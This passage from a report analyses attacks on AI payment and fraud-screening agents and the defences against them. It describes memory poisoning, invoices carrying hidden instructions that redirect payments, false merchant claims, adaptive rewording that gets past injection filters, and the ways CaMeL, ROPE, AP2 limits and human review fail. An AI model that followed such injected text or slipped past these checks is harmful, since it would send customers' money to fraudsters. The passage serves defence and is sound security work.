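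The last of these resembles the attack on ElizaOS agents through their shared memory. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, lists such attacks, known as memory poisoning, among the risks of AI agents in its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). According to *When AI Meets Wall Street*, the tools that banks use for identity checks and anti-money-laundering work are among the most exposed in finance, because they take in outside text and can also act on it.

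The text can contain an instruction, such as "close the case", or just a false explanation. For example, a forged letter might describe a £20,000 transfer as a house deposit. As with a merchant's false stock claim, the agent would need to check the explanation against an independent source, such as the account number that the law firm handling the purchase has published.

Wording that deceives a screening agent once may work on every case that the same agent handles. Fraudsters have always sent forged documents to human analysts too, but analysts differ from one another and can consult each other.

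### One rule, many payments

An attacker could do much more damage by deceiving an agent that writes detection rules than by deceiving one into closing an alert. Closing an alert releases one payment, whereas a bank applies each detection rule to every payment the rule covers.

Suppose the hypothetical bank described earlier holds large transfers to newly opened accounts. Fraudsters have planted false explanations in its old case files, and after reading a batch of them, the bank's agent wrongly concludes that transfers described as rent are nearly always legitimate. It proposes exempting these transfers from the hold. If the bank adopts the exemption and it covers 2% of the bank's million daily payments, 20,000 payments a day lose that protection until someone withdraws the rule. Any fraudster who discovers the exemption can use it by entering "rent" as the payment reference.

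A manipulated rule can also be too strict. One that wrongly flagged an extra 1% of legitimate payments would create about 10,000 more false alarms a day at a bank whose analysts already handle 5,795 alerts. An attacker might want the false alarms to hide other frauds, or might want the rule to block a rival's shop. The attacker might not need to supply any text, because the agent could find the pattern itself after a series of cheap, obvious frauds through the rival's shop.

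The closest experiment concerns access rules, which determine who may open or change a record. *Text2NGAC* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to turn policy documents into such rules and an automatic verifier to check each rule against the document. The researchers added 24 adversarial sentences to documents about CyberChair, software for managing academic conferences. For 16 of the sentences (67%), the system produced the permission the attacker wanted. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 47% to 82%.

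The verifier could not catch these rules, because it checks whether the document supports a rule, and the attacker's sentence did support it. It caught every false rule that had no source sentence. A bank would miss such rules too if it checked a proposed fraud rule only against the cases that prompted it. Running the rule on past payments whose outcomes customers have since confirmed would be a better test and would probably expose a broad exemption like the one for rent. A narrow exemption that helped a single fraudster might still get through.

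### The bank in the Financial Stability Board's report

The best-documented agent that writes fraud rules belongs to a large international bank that the Financial Stability Board describes but does not name. The bank's existing AI systems monitored more than 80 million signals a day, including card payments and online banking activity. The new agent looks for emerging fraud patterns in real time, assesses how serious they are and proposes rules to intercept them. The bank's fraud analysts review and approve each rule before it takes effect.

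According to the report, the agent has helped write or revise three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and helped reduce fraud losses by more than 20% between the first half of the 2025 financial year and the first half of the 2026 financial year.

These details match an announcement that Commonwealth Bank of Australia made in April. But the bank said only that its fraud-detection technology as a whole "played a role" in the lower losses (CommBank, 2026). It had already reported the same fall in February, before it announced the agent. At that time it attributed the fall to AI detection methods and the roughly 40,000 warnings a day that it sends to customers (CommBank, 2026), while its article on one-cent payments mentioned only scam warnings in its app. The agent may well have been running by then and may have helped, but the bank has not published an estimate of its share. The Asian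 Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* repeats the stronger claim that the agent itself helped cut the losses.

Even if the agent deserved all the credit, the figures would not show that it can resist an attack. The 80 million signals measure how much data the bank monitors. The three-quarters figure measures how much the bank relies on the agent, and therefore how many rules a successful attack might affect. Losses fell before the bank announced the agent, when few fraudsters would have known it existed.

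CommBank also reports that testing showed strong fraud detection, but this measures accuracy on fraud the bank already sees. Neither account describes a test in which someone tried to manipulate the agent, or specifies whether it reads free text. If it receives only amounts, times and categories, fraudsters have no obvious way to inject prompts, but they could still create misleading patterns in that data.

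### Experiments on financial-crime agents

There is little published evidence on attacks against screening agents. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) examined 18 sources on using language models to detect or investigate fraud. It found that most included no adversarial testing and that none tested a complete fraud-review process against several kinds of attack. One of the most detailed sources describes the FAA Framework, an agent that investigates credit-card fraud in about seven steps per case. Its developers evaluated it on 500 investigations but did not test it against attacks.

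Gabani warns that the survey has little on fraud screening inside banks, partly because publishing such work can help fraudsters. Some banks may therefore have tested their agents and kept the results private.

The closest thing to a direct test is *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of 31 simulated financial tasks. Each task has a working database, compliance rules and several deliberate weaknesses, with 107 weaknesses in all. *FinVault* uses eight kinds of attack on each weakness, for a total of 856 attacks, and adds 107 legitimate requests to measure false alarms. It judges an attack's success by what the agent did in the simulation, such as approving something it should have refused, rather than by its words alone.

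The table shows six of the ten models tested. In the last column, a weakness counts as exploited if at least one of the eight attacks worked on it.

| Model | Attack success rate, compliance and anti-money-laundering | Attack success rate, all tasks | Weaknesses exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.5% | 6.7% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.1% | 7.4% | 21% |
| GLM-4.7 | 24.5% | 16.5% | 41% |
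| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28.1% | 23.6% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 25.0% | 37.6% | 71% |
| Qwen3-Max | 52.1% | 50.0% | 86% |

The three most resistant models were weakest in compliance and anti-money-laundering, one of the six task categories. The last column is the most relevant to a persistent fraudster, who can try another approach when the first one fails. All ten models were available by January 2026, so the rates are weak evidence about the models banks could choose now.

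The appendix to *FinVault* lists suspicious-transaction analysis, which is very close to a screening agent's real work, under credit and lending. The published percentages fit that grouping, so the compliance column seems to leave this task out. Success rates in the credit column ranged from 2.7% to 41.3%.

A larger limitation is that the attacks arrived as requests from the agent's user. A fraudster can't normally talk to a bank's internal agent and would have to put the text in a document or a payment reference. Models learn to give documents less authority than users, so these indirect attacks may succeed less often. Gabani cites a large public competition that tested such attacks on 13 leading models. All were vulnerable, with between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeding. Even at 0.5%, a fraudster who got text into 200 case files could expect about one success.

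Filters that inspect requests before the agent sees them also performed poorly. The best of the three that Yang and colleagues tested, Llama Guard 4, detected 61% of attacks but also flagged 30% of legitimate requests. If it treated case files the same way, the invented bank would get about 1,700 false warnings a day from its 5,795 alerts. An older version, Llama Guard 3, flagged 44% of legitimate requests but only 37% of attacks, which is worse than flagging at random.

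*AutoRedTrader* (2026) suggests a different defence. It used subtly false financial text to mislead agents that traded bitcoin, and found that the text had less effect when the agents also used past market data. A screening agent could similarly compare a customer's explanation with the account's payment history, which is harder to fake. The study is a reason to test this defence on screening agents, but it doesn't show that the defence works for them, because investigating a payment is quite different from trading.

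### What a bank loses when the payer is software

Banks judge a payment by how the customer behaved while making it, as well as by its amount and payee. Much of this information about behavior means something different when an agent makes the payment.

| Signal | What it can reveal about a person | What changes when an agent pays |
|---|---|---|
| Typing and mouse movements | A thief's rhythm differs from the customer's, and a customer following a scammer's instructions may hesitate | The agent has its own rhythm, or none, and doesn't hesitate |
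| Device and network | A login from an unfamiliar phone or country may come from a thief | The agent may run in a data centre, alongside agents that belong to thousands of other people |
| Timing | A payment at 3 a.m. may be out of character | The agent buys when the price drops |
| Browsing | Going straight to the payment page may suggest an intruder with a plan | The agent may do this every time |

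The amount and the payee are still useful, but perhaps less than before, because an agent that compares prices will often buy from shops its user has never visited. Mastercard similarly writes in a report on agentic commerce that "familiar signals of intent weaken".

A legitimate agent can easily look like an attack because it behaves much like the software criminals use to take over accounts. It logs in from a data centre with the correct password, moves through the pages faster than a person could and pays a new merchant. If agents made 1% of the invented bank's payments and the old signals wrongly flagged a fifth of those, the bank would get 2,000 false alarms from agents alone, compared with the previous 4,995 from all its payments.

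The bank could reduce these by training its fraud-detection model to accept the behaviour of familiar agents. But a familiar agent can still come under an attacker's influence. In the invoice case, if the invoice contained hidden instructions, the software would still log in from the same data centre, with the same credentials and at the usual time. The only visible difference would be the payee's account. In the running-shoe example, even the payee would be the same, because the false claim only persuades the agent to buy the more expensive pair.

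Warnings may also stop working when an agent makes the payment. Many banks interrupt a suspicious transfer to ask the customer whether someone has told them to make it, which can give a person time to reconsider. An agent may treat the question as just another step in completing the transfer, unless the bank sends it directly to the customer.

Banks could replace some of the lost signals by checking a payment against a mandate, where there is one, or by learning how a particular agent normally behaves and looking for changes. *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (2026) proposes looking for signs of attack in an agent's interactions. This would suit a company that runs its own agent. But a bank dealing with someone else's agent usually sees only the login and the payment, because the conversation and web pages that led to them are on other companies'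 systems.

It is also hard to tell how well any of these replacements would work. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (September 2026), a benchmark of fraud detection for agents that spend money, argues that payment professionals already know the types of attack it covers, but that automated agents can now carry them out at machine speed, which defenders cannot currently measure.

### How banks responded in autumn 2026

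On 22 September, six banks (NatWest, Bank of America, Capital One, ING, ASB Bank of New Zealand and Commonwealth Bank of Australia) issued a joint warning about shopping agents, according to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). The banks said they wanted to support the technology and that customers were enthusiastic about it, but that it was developing faster than industry standards and consumer protections.

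The banks gave two examples of what could go wrong. An agent might ask for a customer's card details and type them straight into a website, or it might steer the customer towards a payment method with weaker protection. Neither requires an attacker. In the first case, the bank may see what looks like an ordinary online card payment without knowing that an agent made it. The second is a real risk to consumers, but banks also earn fees from card payments, which gives them a commercial reason to raise it.

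They planned to discuss proposals with policymakers, including disclosure whenever an agent takes part in a transaction, more transparency about how agents make decisions, and safeguards for customer data. Disclosure would help a bank tell a customer's agent from a thief's software, provided that thieves could not make the same declaration. It would not reveal that an attacker had manipulated the agent, because a manipulated agent could still identify itself truthfully. Transparency could help more with that problem if it let the bank see what the agent had read before choosing a payee.

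A month later, on 22 October, PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026), citing Reuters and Axios, reported that major American banks were detecting and deleting outside agents that had taken actions in customers' accounts without the banks' authorisation. An Axios reporter said in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that in many cases customers had given the agent their username or password. This broke the banks' terms of service, and the banks had not had a chance to vet the agents.

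An agent with a customer's password has the same access to online banking as the customer. The customer may have asked it only to check a balance or pay one bill, but the bank has no record of that limit. Banks therefore had good reason to remove these agents even without evidence that any had made a fraudulent payment. Neither report says how many agents the banks removed or whether customers lost money.

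The removals show that banks can recognise at least some outside agents, most likely those that don't try to pass as human. A customer whose agent keeps losing access might switch to one that imitates a person more convincingly, which would make screening harder. Banks could weaken that incentive by letting agents connect under their own identity, with only the access the customer chose to give.

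## Controls that limit the loss when an agent is deceived

Prevention, such as training a model to ignore instructions in an invoice, makes it less likely that an attacker will deceive an agent, while containment limits the damage if one does. A £1,000 payment limit is containment because it applies whether or not the agent has been deceived.

Limits enforced by ordinary code matter most against an attacker who keeps trying, because repeated attempts do not weaken them. If each attempt to deceive an agent had an independent 2% chance of success, 100 attempts would give the attacker an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

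Controls can act at six points: the model's training, the text it reads, its planning, the payment it proposes, the credentials it can access and later monitoring.

### Results on banking tasks

AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, gives an agent working tools in a simulated environment. Its banking part pairs each of 16 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill saved in a file, with each of nine attacker goals, making 144 attack cases. Its built-in attack has fixed wording, so a defence can score well just by recognising that wording.

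*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a second language model to rewrite the attack for each agent and defence over six rounds. The only feedback was how often each version worked. The paper tested ten defences on five models, and the table shows seven of those defences on two of the models.

| Defence | What it does | GPT-4o-mini, fixed attack | GPT-4o-mini, adapted attack | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, adapted attack | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ordinary tasks completed |
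|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 63.9% | 67.4% | 13.2% | 15 of 16 |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text with delimiters | 61.8% | 56.9% | 9.7% | 7 of 16 |
| PIGuard | Deletes sentences that a classifier finds suspicious | 0% | 56.3% | 9.0% | 16 of 16 |
| DataFilter | Uses a language model to remove injected instructions | 22.2% | 40.3% | 12.5% | 16 of 16 |
| Progent | Limits tool calls with a policy that a language model writes and updates | 8.3% | 10.4% | 6.9% | 13 of 16 |
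| DRIFT | Holds the agent to a plan, with a language model as judge | 4.9% | 10.4% | 2.8% | 13 of 16 |
| CaMeL | Separates planning from outside text | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6 of 16 |
| ROPE | Checks where each payee came from | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13 of 16 |

Stronger models are now available, so the comparison between defences is more useful than the rates themselves. Each figure comes from a single run, and zero successes in 144 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%. Several of the researchers developed ROPE, so its result needs independent confirmation. The researchers tested CaMeL using its developers' own software and policies.

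### Training the model and filtering its input

A developer can train a model on attacks as well as on general rules about whose instructions to follow. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes a method that attacks an undefended model, then uses reinforcement learning to train it on the attacks that worked.

In AutoDojo's banking tests, the choice of model affected the attack success rate more than any filter did. With no added defence, the adapted attack succeeded 67.4% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 2.1% on Claude Haiku 4.5. These models differ in many ways besides their training against injection, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of that training alone. A payment network also can't choose which model each of its partners uses, and training a model to refuse injected commands does little against false factual claims.

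Filters are easier to add because they leave the model unchanged. PIGuard stopped every fixed attack in the banking tests, but on GPT-4o-mini its failure rate rose to 56.3% once the attack adapted. In an example from Ma and colleagues that closely resembles the invoice case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill. PIGuard removes the fixed attack because its sentences read like orders to an assistant. The adapted version has no such sentences and presents the attacker's account as the bill's new payment details. PIGuard lets the whole bill through, and the agent pays the attacker.

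The filter was unlikely to work here, because a real bill also contains payment details. Attacks succeeded more often when the user specified less and the agent had to rely more on documents. Across AgentDojo's banking, messaging and travel tasks, adapted attacks on GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard succeeded 17.3% of the time when the request gave every detail. The rate was 31.1% when the agent had to find a detail in outside text, and 54.2% when that text determined the whole action.

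Filters can also delete information that the agent needs. PIGuard did not reduce completion of the banking tasks, but across all three sets of tasks it cut DeepSeek-V4-Flash's completion rate from 89.5% to 45.6%. Louck and colleagues found similar weaknesses in a scanner they built for merchants' text. It wrongly blocked 12% of a deliberately varied set of 50 honest texts. When two language models rewrote attacks to evade the scanner, 79% of the instructions to alter a cart got past it.

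### Separating the plan from outside text

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others published in 2025, assumes that outside text may deceive any model that reads it, and gives that model no power to act. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain the design. Applied to an invoice, it would work roughly like this:

1. A planning model reads the owner's request but not the invoice. It writes a short program to open the invoice, extract the account number and amount, and make the payment.
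2. A quarantined model, which can't use any tools, reads the invoice and returns the two values. The planning model never sees them.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It tracks where each value came from and checks a security policy before every tool call.

If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to forward the owner's emails, nothing happens, because the program has no step for forwarding emails. Outside text can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a new one.

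A changed account number is harder to stop, because the plan already includes paying whatever account the invoice gives. The quarantined model returns the fraudster's account number, and the program pays it. Separation alone does not prevent this fraud, so CaMeL also needs a policy on payees, such as one that accepts account numbers only from the owner or the supplier records. The version in the banking tests had such policies, which helps explain its perfect score.

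Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance as comparable to that of other agents, while Louck and colleagues report a loss of several percentage points. In AutoDojo's banking tests, however, it completed only 6 tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 15 for the undefended agent. Ma and colleagues cite earlier tests in which CaMeL completed no tasks with any model on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which agents often have to change their plans. They did not run it on AgentDyn themselves because it would need extensive policies for each set of tasks. A business using CaMeL for payments would also have to write and maintain such policies.

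CaMeL also does not protect choices that the user delegates. If the program uses the quarantined model to pick the best running shoes, a false claim that one pair is discontinued can still determine which pair it picks.

### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses it. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, but the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider.

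The first two agents treated the database's contents as untrusted data and kept to their plans. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. As a result, its planning model read the attacker's instruction and added a step to email the outsider. The same could happen if a shopping agent passed a merchant's text to a separate payment agent.

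Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last two rates are so close that the demonstration is better evidence of the weakness than the average success rate is. Agents also completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

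### Checking where the payee came from

Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, propose a deterministic check that lets the agent change its plan but restricts where it can get a payee. ROPE stands for Routed Origin Policy Enforcement. Before the task begins, a language model reads the user's request, and no outside text, and decides which of three sources may supply the payee:

- the request itself
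- a sender whom the user named and whose identity the platform has verified
- the user's own protected records, such as past payments

When the agent proposes a payment, ordinary code searches for the account number in text from the permitted sources. If the number appears only in an untrusted invoice, the code blocks the payment. Rewording the invoice does not help the attacker, because the code never interprets the invoice's wording.

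On AgentDyn, ROPE kept the attack success rate at 0.2–0.3% across four models and retained up to 84% of the tasks that an undefended agent completed. Its security depends partly on the language model that chooses the sources. With a cheaper model in that role, the attack success rate rose as high as 5.8%. Preventing that model from relaxing the default rules reduced the rate to zero, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

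The check can also block honest payments. In one AgentDyn task, a user asks the agent to pay an electricity bill, and the payee's account number appears only in the bill. ROPE blocks the payment, just as it would if a fraudster had written the number. Of the 96 ordinary tasks that failed after ROPE blocked something, 83 needed a value that appeared only in text an attacker could have written.

ROPE would not catch a fraudster who had taken over a supplier's real mailbox if the owner had named that supplier as a source, because the platform would correctly verify the address. It also cannot tell whether the agent has chosen the right payee from several permitted ones. ROPE has difficulty with amounts too, because an agent may correctly calculate a total that appears in no document.

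### Spending limits and payee lists in the invoice case

Suppose the small business in the invoice case adds a £3,000 daily budget to its £1,000 payment cap, and the owner discovers the fraud after two days. The most the fraudster can take is:

£3,000 × 2 = £6,000

The payment cap does not affect this total, but it forces the fraudster to split the money into at least six payments, which gives the bank and the owner more chances to notice the fraud.

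The calculation assumes that the budget covers any 24-hour period. If it resets at midnight, 48 hours can include parts of three calendar dates, and the maximum rises to £9,000. The software that enforces the budget must also count payments by every agent and under every mandate, and keep the running total where no agent can change it.

A list of verified payee accounts would stop this fraud, because the fraudster's account is not on it. But some businesses may let the agent update supplier records. A deceived agent could then add the fraudster's bank details to those records before making the payment, and the payment would pass the check. ROPE, by Ma and colleagues, gives a general condition for preventing this: any value that the agent writes into a trusted record must either come from the platform itself or pass a check at least as strict as the later checks that rely on that record.

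| Controls in place | Most the fraudster can take in two days |
|---|---|
| £1,000 payment cap | No fixed maximum |
| Payment cap and £3,000 daily budget | £6,000 |
| Both limits and a payee list the agent cannot change | Nothing through a new account |
| Both limits and a payee list the agent can change | £6,000 |

A protected list adds work, because someone has to verify each new supplier before the agent can pay it. It also does not stop a listed supplier from sending a false or duplicate invoice, so the budget is still useful.

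These figures are for one customer. If 10,000 businesses had the same agent and the same limits, and one attack worked on all of them, the maximum loss would be £60 million. A bank or agent provider may therefore need its own limit on total payments to a newly added account.

Stantchev built spending limits into software for x402, the stablecoin payment method. The software checks every payment against a maximum amount, a rolling 24-hour total and a maximum for each website host. These limits would reduce the loss if a malicious server inflated its price or kept the agent making small payments in a loop. The software also blocks repeated requests and removes personal data from the descriptions sent with each payment.

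Stantchev measured only the personal-data filter, using 2,000 synthetic payment descriptions. About 97% of what the filter flagged was personal data, and its overall score implies that it caught roughly 83% of the personal data present. It took no more than 5.73 milliseconds for 99% of requests. These results do not show how well the spending limits work. The limits use simple arithmetic, so the main thing to test is whether the running total stays correct when several copies of the agent pay at once.

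### AP2's argument that constraints bound the loss

AP2 relies on similar reasoning. AP2's security page makes an argument that can be set out in three steps:

1. Nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so any agent might act against its user.
2. Mandates contain constraints, and ordinary code outside the model checks them before the payment goes through.
3. A deceived agent therefore cannot exceed the constraints, so the worst possible financial effect is "strictly bounded".

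The AutoDojo results support the first step, since each filter failed to stop the adapted attack on at least one model. The second step is true only if someone fills in the constraints. Louck and colleagues point out that AP2's sample agent for users who are present leaves the constraints empty. AP2's software tests confirm that an empty list produces no violations, so a purchase of any size passes unless the user rejects the cart.

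AP2's constraints do work when someone has filled them in. Louck and colleagues collected bad outcomes from attacks on 27 models and ran AP2's checking code on them. They used the kinds of limits that the sample agent for absent users sets:

| What the attack changed | Number of cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Who received the money | 634 | The payee list rejected all of them |
| The price charged | 534 | A maximum set at the requested price rejected all of them |
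| The items in the cart, with the total unchanged | 597 | The maximum accepted all of them |
| Which product the agent chose | 567 | A tight maximum rejected all of them, but a generous one would not |

The researchers ran these checks on recorded results and did not attack that sample agent directly. The table still shows that a payee list and a maximum amount stop different attacks, and that neither checks what is in the cart.

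A second objection is that the agent looks up payment methods before any mandate exists, so AP2's bound does not cover the privacy breach when an attacker makes the agent look up another customer.

The third objection is that a bad purchase can fall within the limits. If the maximum is $200, an agent that believes a false claim can buy the $160 running shoes instead of the $120 pair. AP2's conclusion is still correct, because the user loses no more than $200, but the user did not get what they wanted.

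They also require that an agent reuse an open mandate only while its total spending stays within cumulative limits. AP2 allows but does not require verifiers to reject overlapping purchases. Without that check, a $200 maximum limits each purchase but not the total. AP2's argument therefore holds for money if every mandate has a maximum and a payee list, and if a verifier that the agent cannot influence keeps the running total. Even then, a user with three open mandates of $200 each could lose $600.

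### What A-VIP blocks and what it only flags

Louck and colleagues designed A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection) to fill these gaps. It has a separate control for each of their three attacks.

| Attack | A-VIP's control | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looks up another customer's payment methods | Ties the lookup to the user's login session | Blocks it |
| The agent alters the cart | Compares the cart with the listing that the agent displayed | Blocks it |
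| A false claim leads the agent to choose a dearer product | Asks the user to confirm the extra spending | Flags it |

The first control keeps customer details out of the agent's reach. The agent gives the credential provider a session number, and the provider identifies who logged in to that session and returns a single-use token that works for only one merchant and one cart. The agent cannot request another customer's details because the request has no field for a customer's name.

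The researchers tested the design with a model checker, a program that explores every possible state of a small version of a system. It found no way for a merchant's text to expose another customer. This result assumes that the credential provider is honest and that the cryptography works. The researchers acknowledge that an ordinary access check by the provider would also stop this leak, but their token also protects against its reuse with another merchant or cart. Both the credential provider and the merchant's payment processor have to change their software to adopt it, and the leak remains possible at merchants that still use the old lookup.

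The second control records each product and price when the agent displays it. It later rejects a signed cart that contains an unlisted item, a changed price, too large a quantity or a wrong total. It also rejects payment to anyone other than the merchant that displayed the product. These tests, together with checks for reused mandates, caught all seven kinds of cart manipulation that the researchers tried, typically in well under a millisecond.

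They report no false alarms, but they tested this on 68 carts from their own false-claim attacks, in which the products and prices were genuine. Real checkouts are messier, and a shop that added a delivery charge at the last step, without listing it earlier or having the user authorise it, would presumably fail the test.

The third control compares the agent's choice with the cheapest product that meets the user's request. If the agent picks a more expensive product and the user has set no budget, the software asks the user to confirm. This control flagged all 68 successful false-claim attacks, but it also interrupted all 16 honest requests in which the more expensive product was the right choice and the user had set no budget. It did not ask for confirmation on eight similar requests that included a budget.

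Louck and colleagues conclude that a stated budget removes these interruptions without weakening the protection. That seems right only for tight budgets. If the software treats a $200 budget as approval for anything cheaper, it will not flag the switch from $120 shoes to $160 ones. It also misses an attack that promotes the cheapest product, which an attacker who sells poor-quality goods might attempt.

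Hiding credentials from an agent also does not prevent their misuse. In the Grok wallet case, the attacker got Bankr's agent to make the payment without ever obtaining a private key. Businesses therefore need to limit what an agent can do with a credential as well as whether it can see one.

### Monitoring after the payment

Monitoring can shorten the time before someone discovers a loss, but it cannot prevent the first one. Stantchev's x402 software records every payment it allows or blocks. Each entry includes a code calculated from the previous entry, so later changes to the log are detectable. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent keeps a record of what the user authorised, which can help settle a dispute. These records help the owner discover fraud sooner only if a person or program checks them, and Stantchev did not measure how quickly that happens.

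In the invoice case, checking the payments every day rather than every two days would reduce the maximum loss from £6,000 to £3,000. Checking every hour would not lower the maximum further, because the fraudster could send three £1,000 invoices at once and the agent could pay them all within minutes. To lower it, the owner would have to reduce the daily budget or delay payments to new accounts.

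## What human approval and review can catch

The owner in the invoice case could supervise the agent in ways other than checking its payments once a day. A person can approve each payment, approve the rules or limits under which payments run, review a sample afterwards, or stop the system. "Human oversight" can mean any of these, but they catch different errors.

| What the person does | What it can catch | In the invoice case |
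|---|---|---|
| Approves each payment | A wrong payee, amount or purchase, before the money moves | The owner can stop the first false invoice, if the screen shows the new account |
| Approves rules or limits | A missing or overly generous limit | The owner can add a payee list, but nobody looks at payments within the limits |
| Reviews a sample afterwards | Errors that recur | The owner may find the fraud after paying several false invoices |
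| Stops the system | Nothing by itself, but it prevents further losses | The owner can switch off the agent once someone notices the fraud |

Approving a limit takes little time, but a mistake in the limit affects every later payment. At the bank in the Financial Stability Board's case study, analysts approve each fraud rule that the agent proposes. The Asian Banker calls this the most hands-on kind of oversight, but no one has to approve the payments that a rule lets through.

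A sample can easily miss a short fraud. If the owner checks one payment in ten at random and the fraudster sends six false invoices, the sample has a 47% chance of including at least one. A clean sample is also weak evidence that the agent will resist an attack, since it may contain no attacks.

Stopping the system works only if someone can take over its tasks. A small business can go back to paying invoices by hand, but a bank that switches off its screening agent needs enough analysts to handle the alerts.

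The Financial Stability Board (FSB) listed six common forms of oversight in its June 2026 consultation. These include "human-in-the-loop" oversight, in which a person approves every decision, and "human-on-the-loop" oversight, in which a person steps in periodically or when necessary. Under "human-in-command" oversight, people set the system's guardrails and decide how much it may do alone. A "kill switch" can shut the system down completely or hand its work back to people in stages. "AI-in-the-loop" oversight uses AI to help people monitor other AI.

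The sixth form, "contestability", lets people appeal against a decision. A customer whose bank wrongly blocks a payment will know and can complain, but a shopper whose agent relied on a false stock claim has no reason to appeal.

### The argument against approving every payment

The argument that case-by-case approval cannot protect agent payments has three premises:

1. There are too many payments for people to review each one properly.
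2. People who see mostly legitimate requests come to approve them by default.
3. Reviewers often rely on evidence that the attacker has shaped.

Each premise is a problem on its own. For example, a business owner who receives two invoices a week has time to read both, but a fraudster may still have written what the owner reads.

### Too many payments

The invented bank gets about 5,800 alerts a day. At five minutes each, they take 483 hours to review, a full day's work for about 60 people. To cover weekends as well, the bank would need about 85 staff, before allowing for holidays. That is expensive but feasible for a large bank. Reviewers would spend about 36 minutes for each of the 800 frauds the bank catches a day.

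Reviewing all one million payments would take more than 10,000 people a day. If agents made 1% of the payments and people reviewed only those, the bank would still need about 104 reviewers. It could save money by allowing less time for each case. Twelve people could review the 5,800 alerts at one minute each, but a minute is too short to call a customer or look up a payee.

The FSB calls real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions impractical as the use of agents grows. It notes that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make an error in any of them. This matters less for payments than for some other tasks. Usually only one of those steps moves money, so an owner who checks that step carefully doesn't have to watch the rest.

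Banks and insurers raised similar concerns at three roundtables in late 2025, which the Bank of England (2026) summarised in February. Participants said that AI agents challenged the idea of keeping a human in the loop, and several wanted risk management to put more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) also record members saying that keeping a human in the loop might become increasingly strained as firms adopted agents.

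These are the views of participants, not of the Bank, and firms have a commercial interest in needing fewer reviewers. But the arithmetic supports their view on reviewing every payment, though not on reviewing only the payments that screening has flagged.

### Approving by default

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output uncritically. Approval fatigue is a loss of attention after many similar requests. Both are more likely when nearly every request is legitimate.

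At the invented bank, about 86% of alerts are false alarms, so an analyst who released every payment without reading the case would be right about 86% of the time. If one agent payment in 1,000 were fraudulent, someone who approved them all would be right 99.9% of the time. A manager who measured only accuracy might rate that person above a careful colleague who occasionally stopped a legitimate payment.

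Reviewers also have an incentive to approve payments, because a customer whose payment is late may complain the same day, while a fraud may take weeks to be discovered.

Psychologists have measured automation bias in pilots and clinicians, but those jobs differ too much from approving payments for the rates to carry over. The FSB warns against assuming that AI output is nearly always correct, or that involving a person is enough to make oversight effective. It recommends investigating reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes, but gives no figures for how often this happens. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were legitimate.

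Unnecessary prompts probably make people more likely to approve purchases without checking them. When the user had set no budget, A-VIP, a proposed protection for AP2, interrupted honest purchases of more expensive products as well as manipulated ones. Real shoppers would presumably see far more honest requests than attacks, and might learn to approve them all. The tests of A-VIP did not measure how people responded to the prompts.

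Careless approvals can also affect later decisions. The FSB suggests using reviewers' decisions, including their overrides, to improve the AI system. This is sensible if the reviewers are careful, but if they approve by default, the system may learn to treat the frauds they approve as legitimate, much as a fraud-detection model does when it trains on unreported frauds.

### Evidence the attacker has shaped

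Suppose the owner in the invoice case reads every request carefully. The agent reports that a regular supplier is due £900. The owner opens the invoice, which looks ordinary because the instructions to the agent are hidden. The supplier's name and the amount match.

The account number in the payment request is the only useful clue. It helps only if the approval screen shows it and the owner can compare it with the supplier's previous account. Even if a trusted display shows the request accurately, the owner may not know that the account is wrong.

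Experiments support this premise better than the other two, although they tested software rather than human reviewers. False stock claims produced carts that passed A-VIP's checks on price, payee and total, and a shopper reviewing one of these carts would probably have seen nothing wrong either.

The verifier in the access-rules experiment failed for a similar reason. The attacker had written part of the document it relied on. A person checking a rule against the same document could make the same mistake.

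The FSB recommends documenting an agent's reasoning at each decision point, along with the tools and data it used. The reasoning alone may not help a reviewer, because a deceived agent can give a plausible explanation, such as a supplier changing banks. A log would be more useful if it showed that the new account number came from an emailed invoice and is not in the supplier records.

The three premises are strong reasons not to rely on a person to approve every payment. Human approval may still be useful, because a business can choose which payments a person reviews and what information that person sees.

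### Making approval more useful

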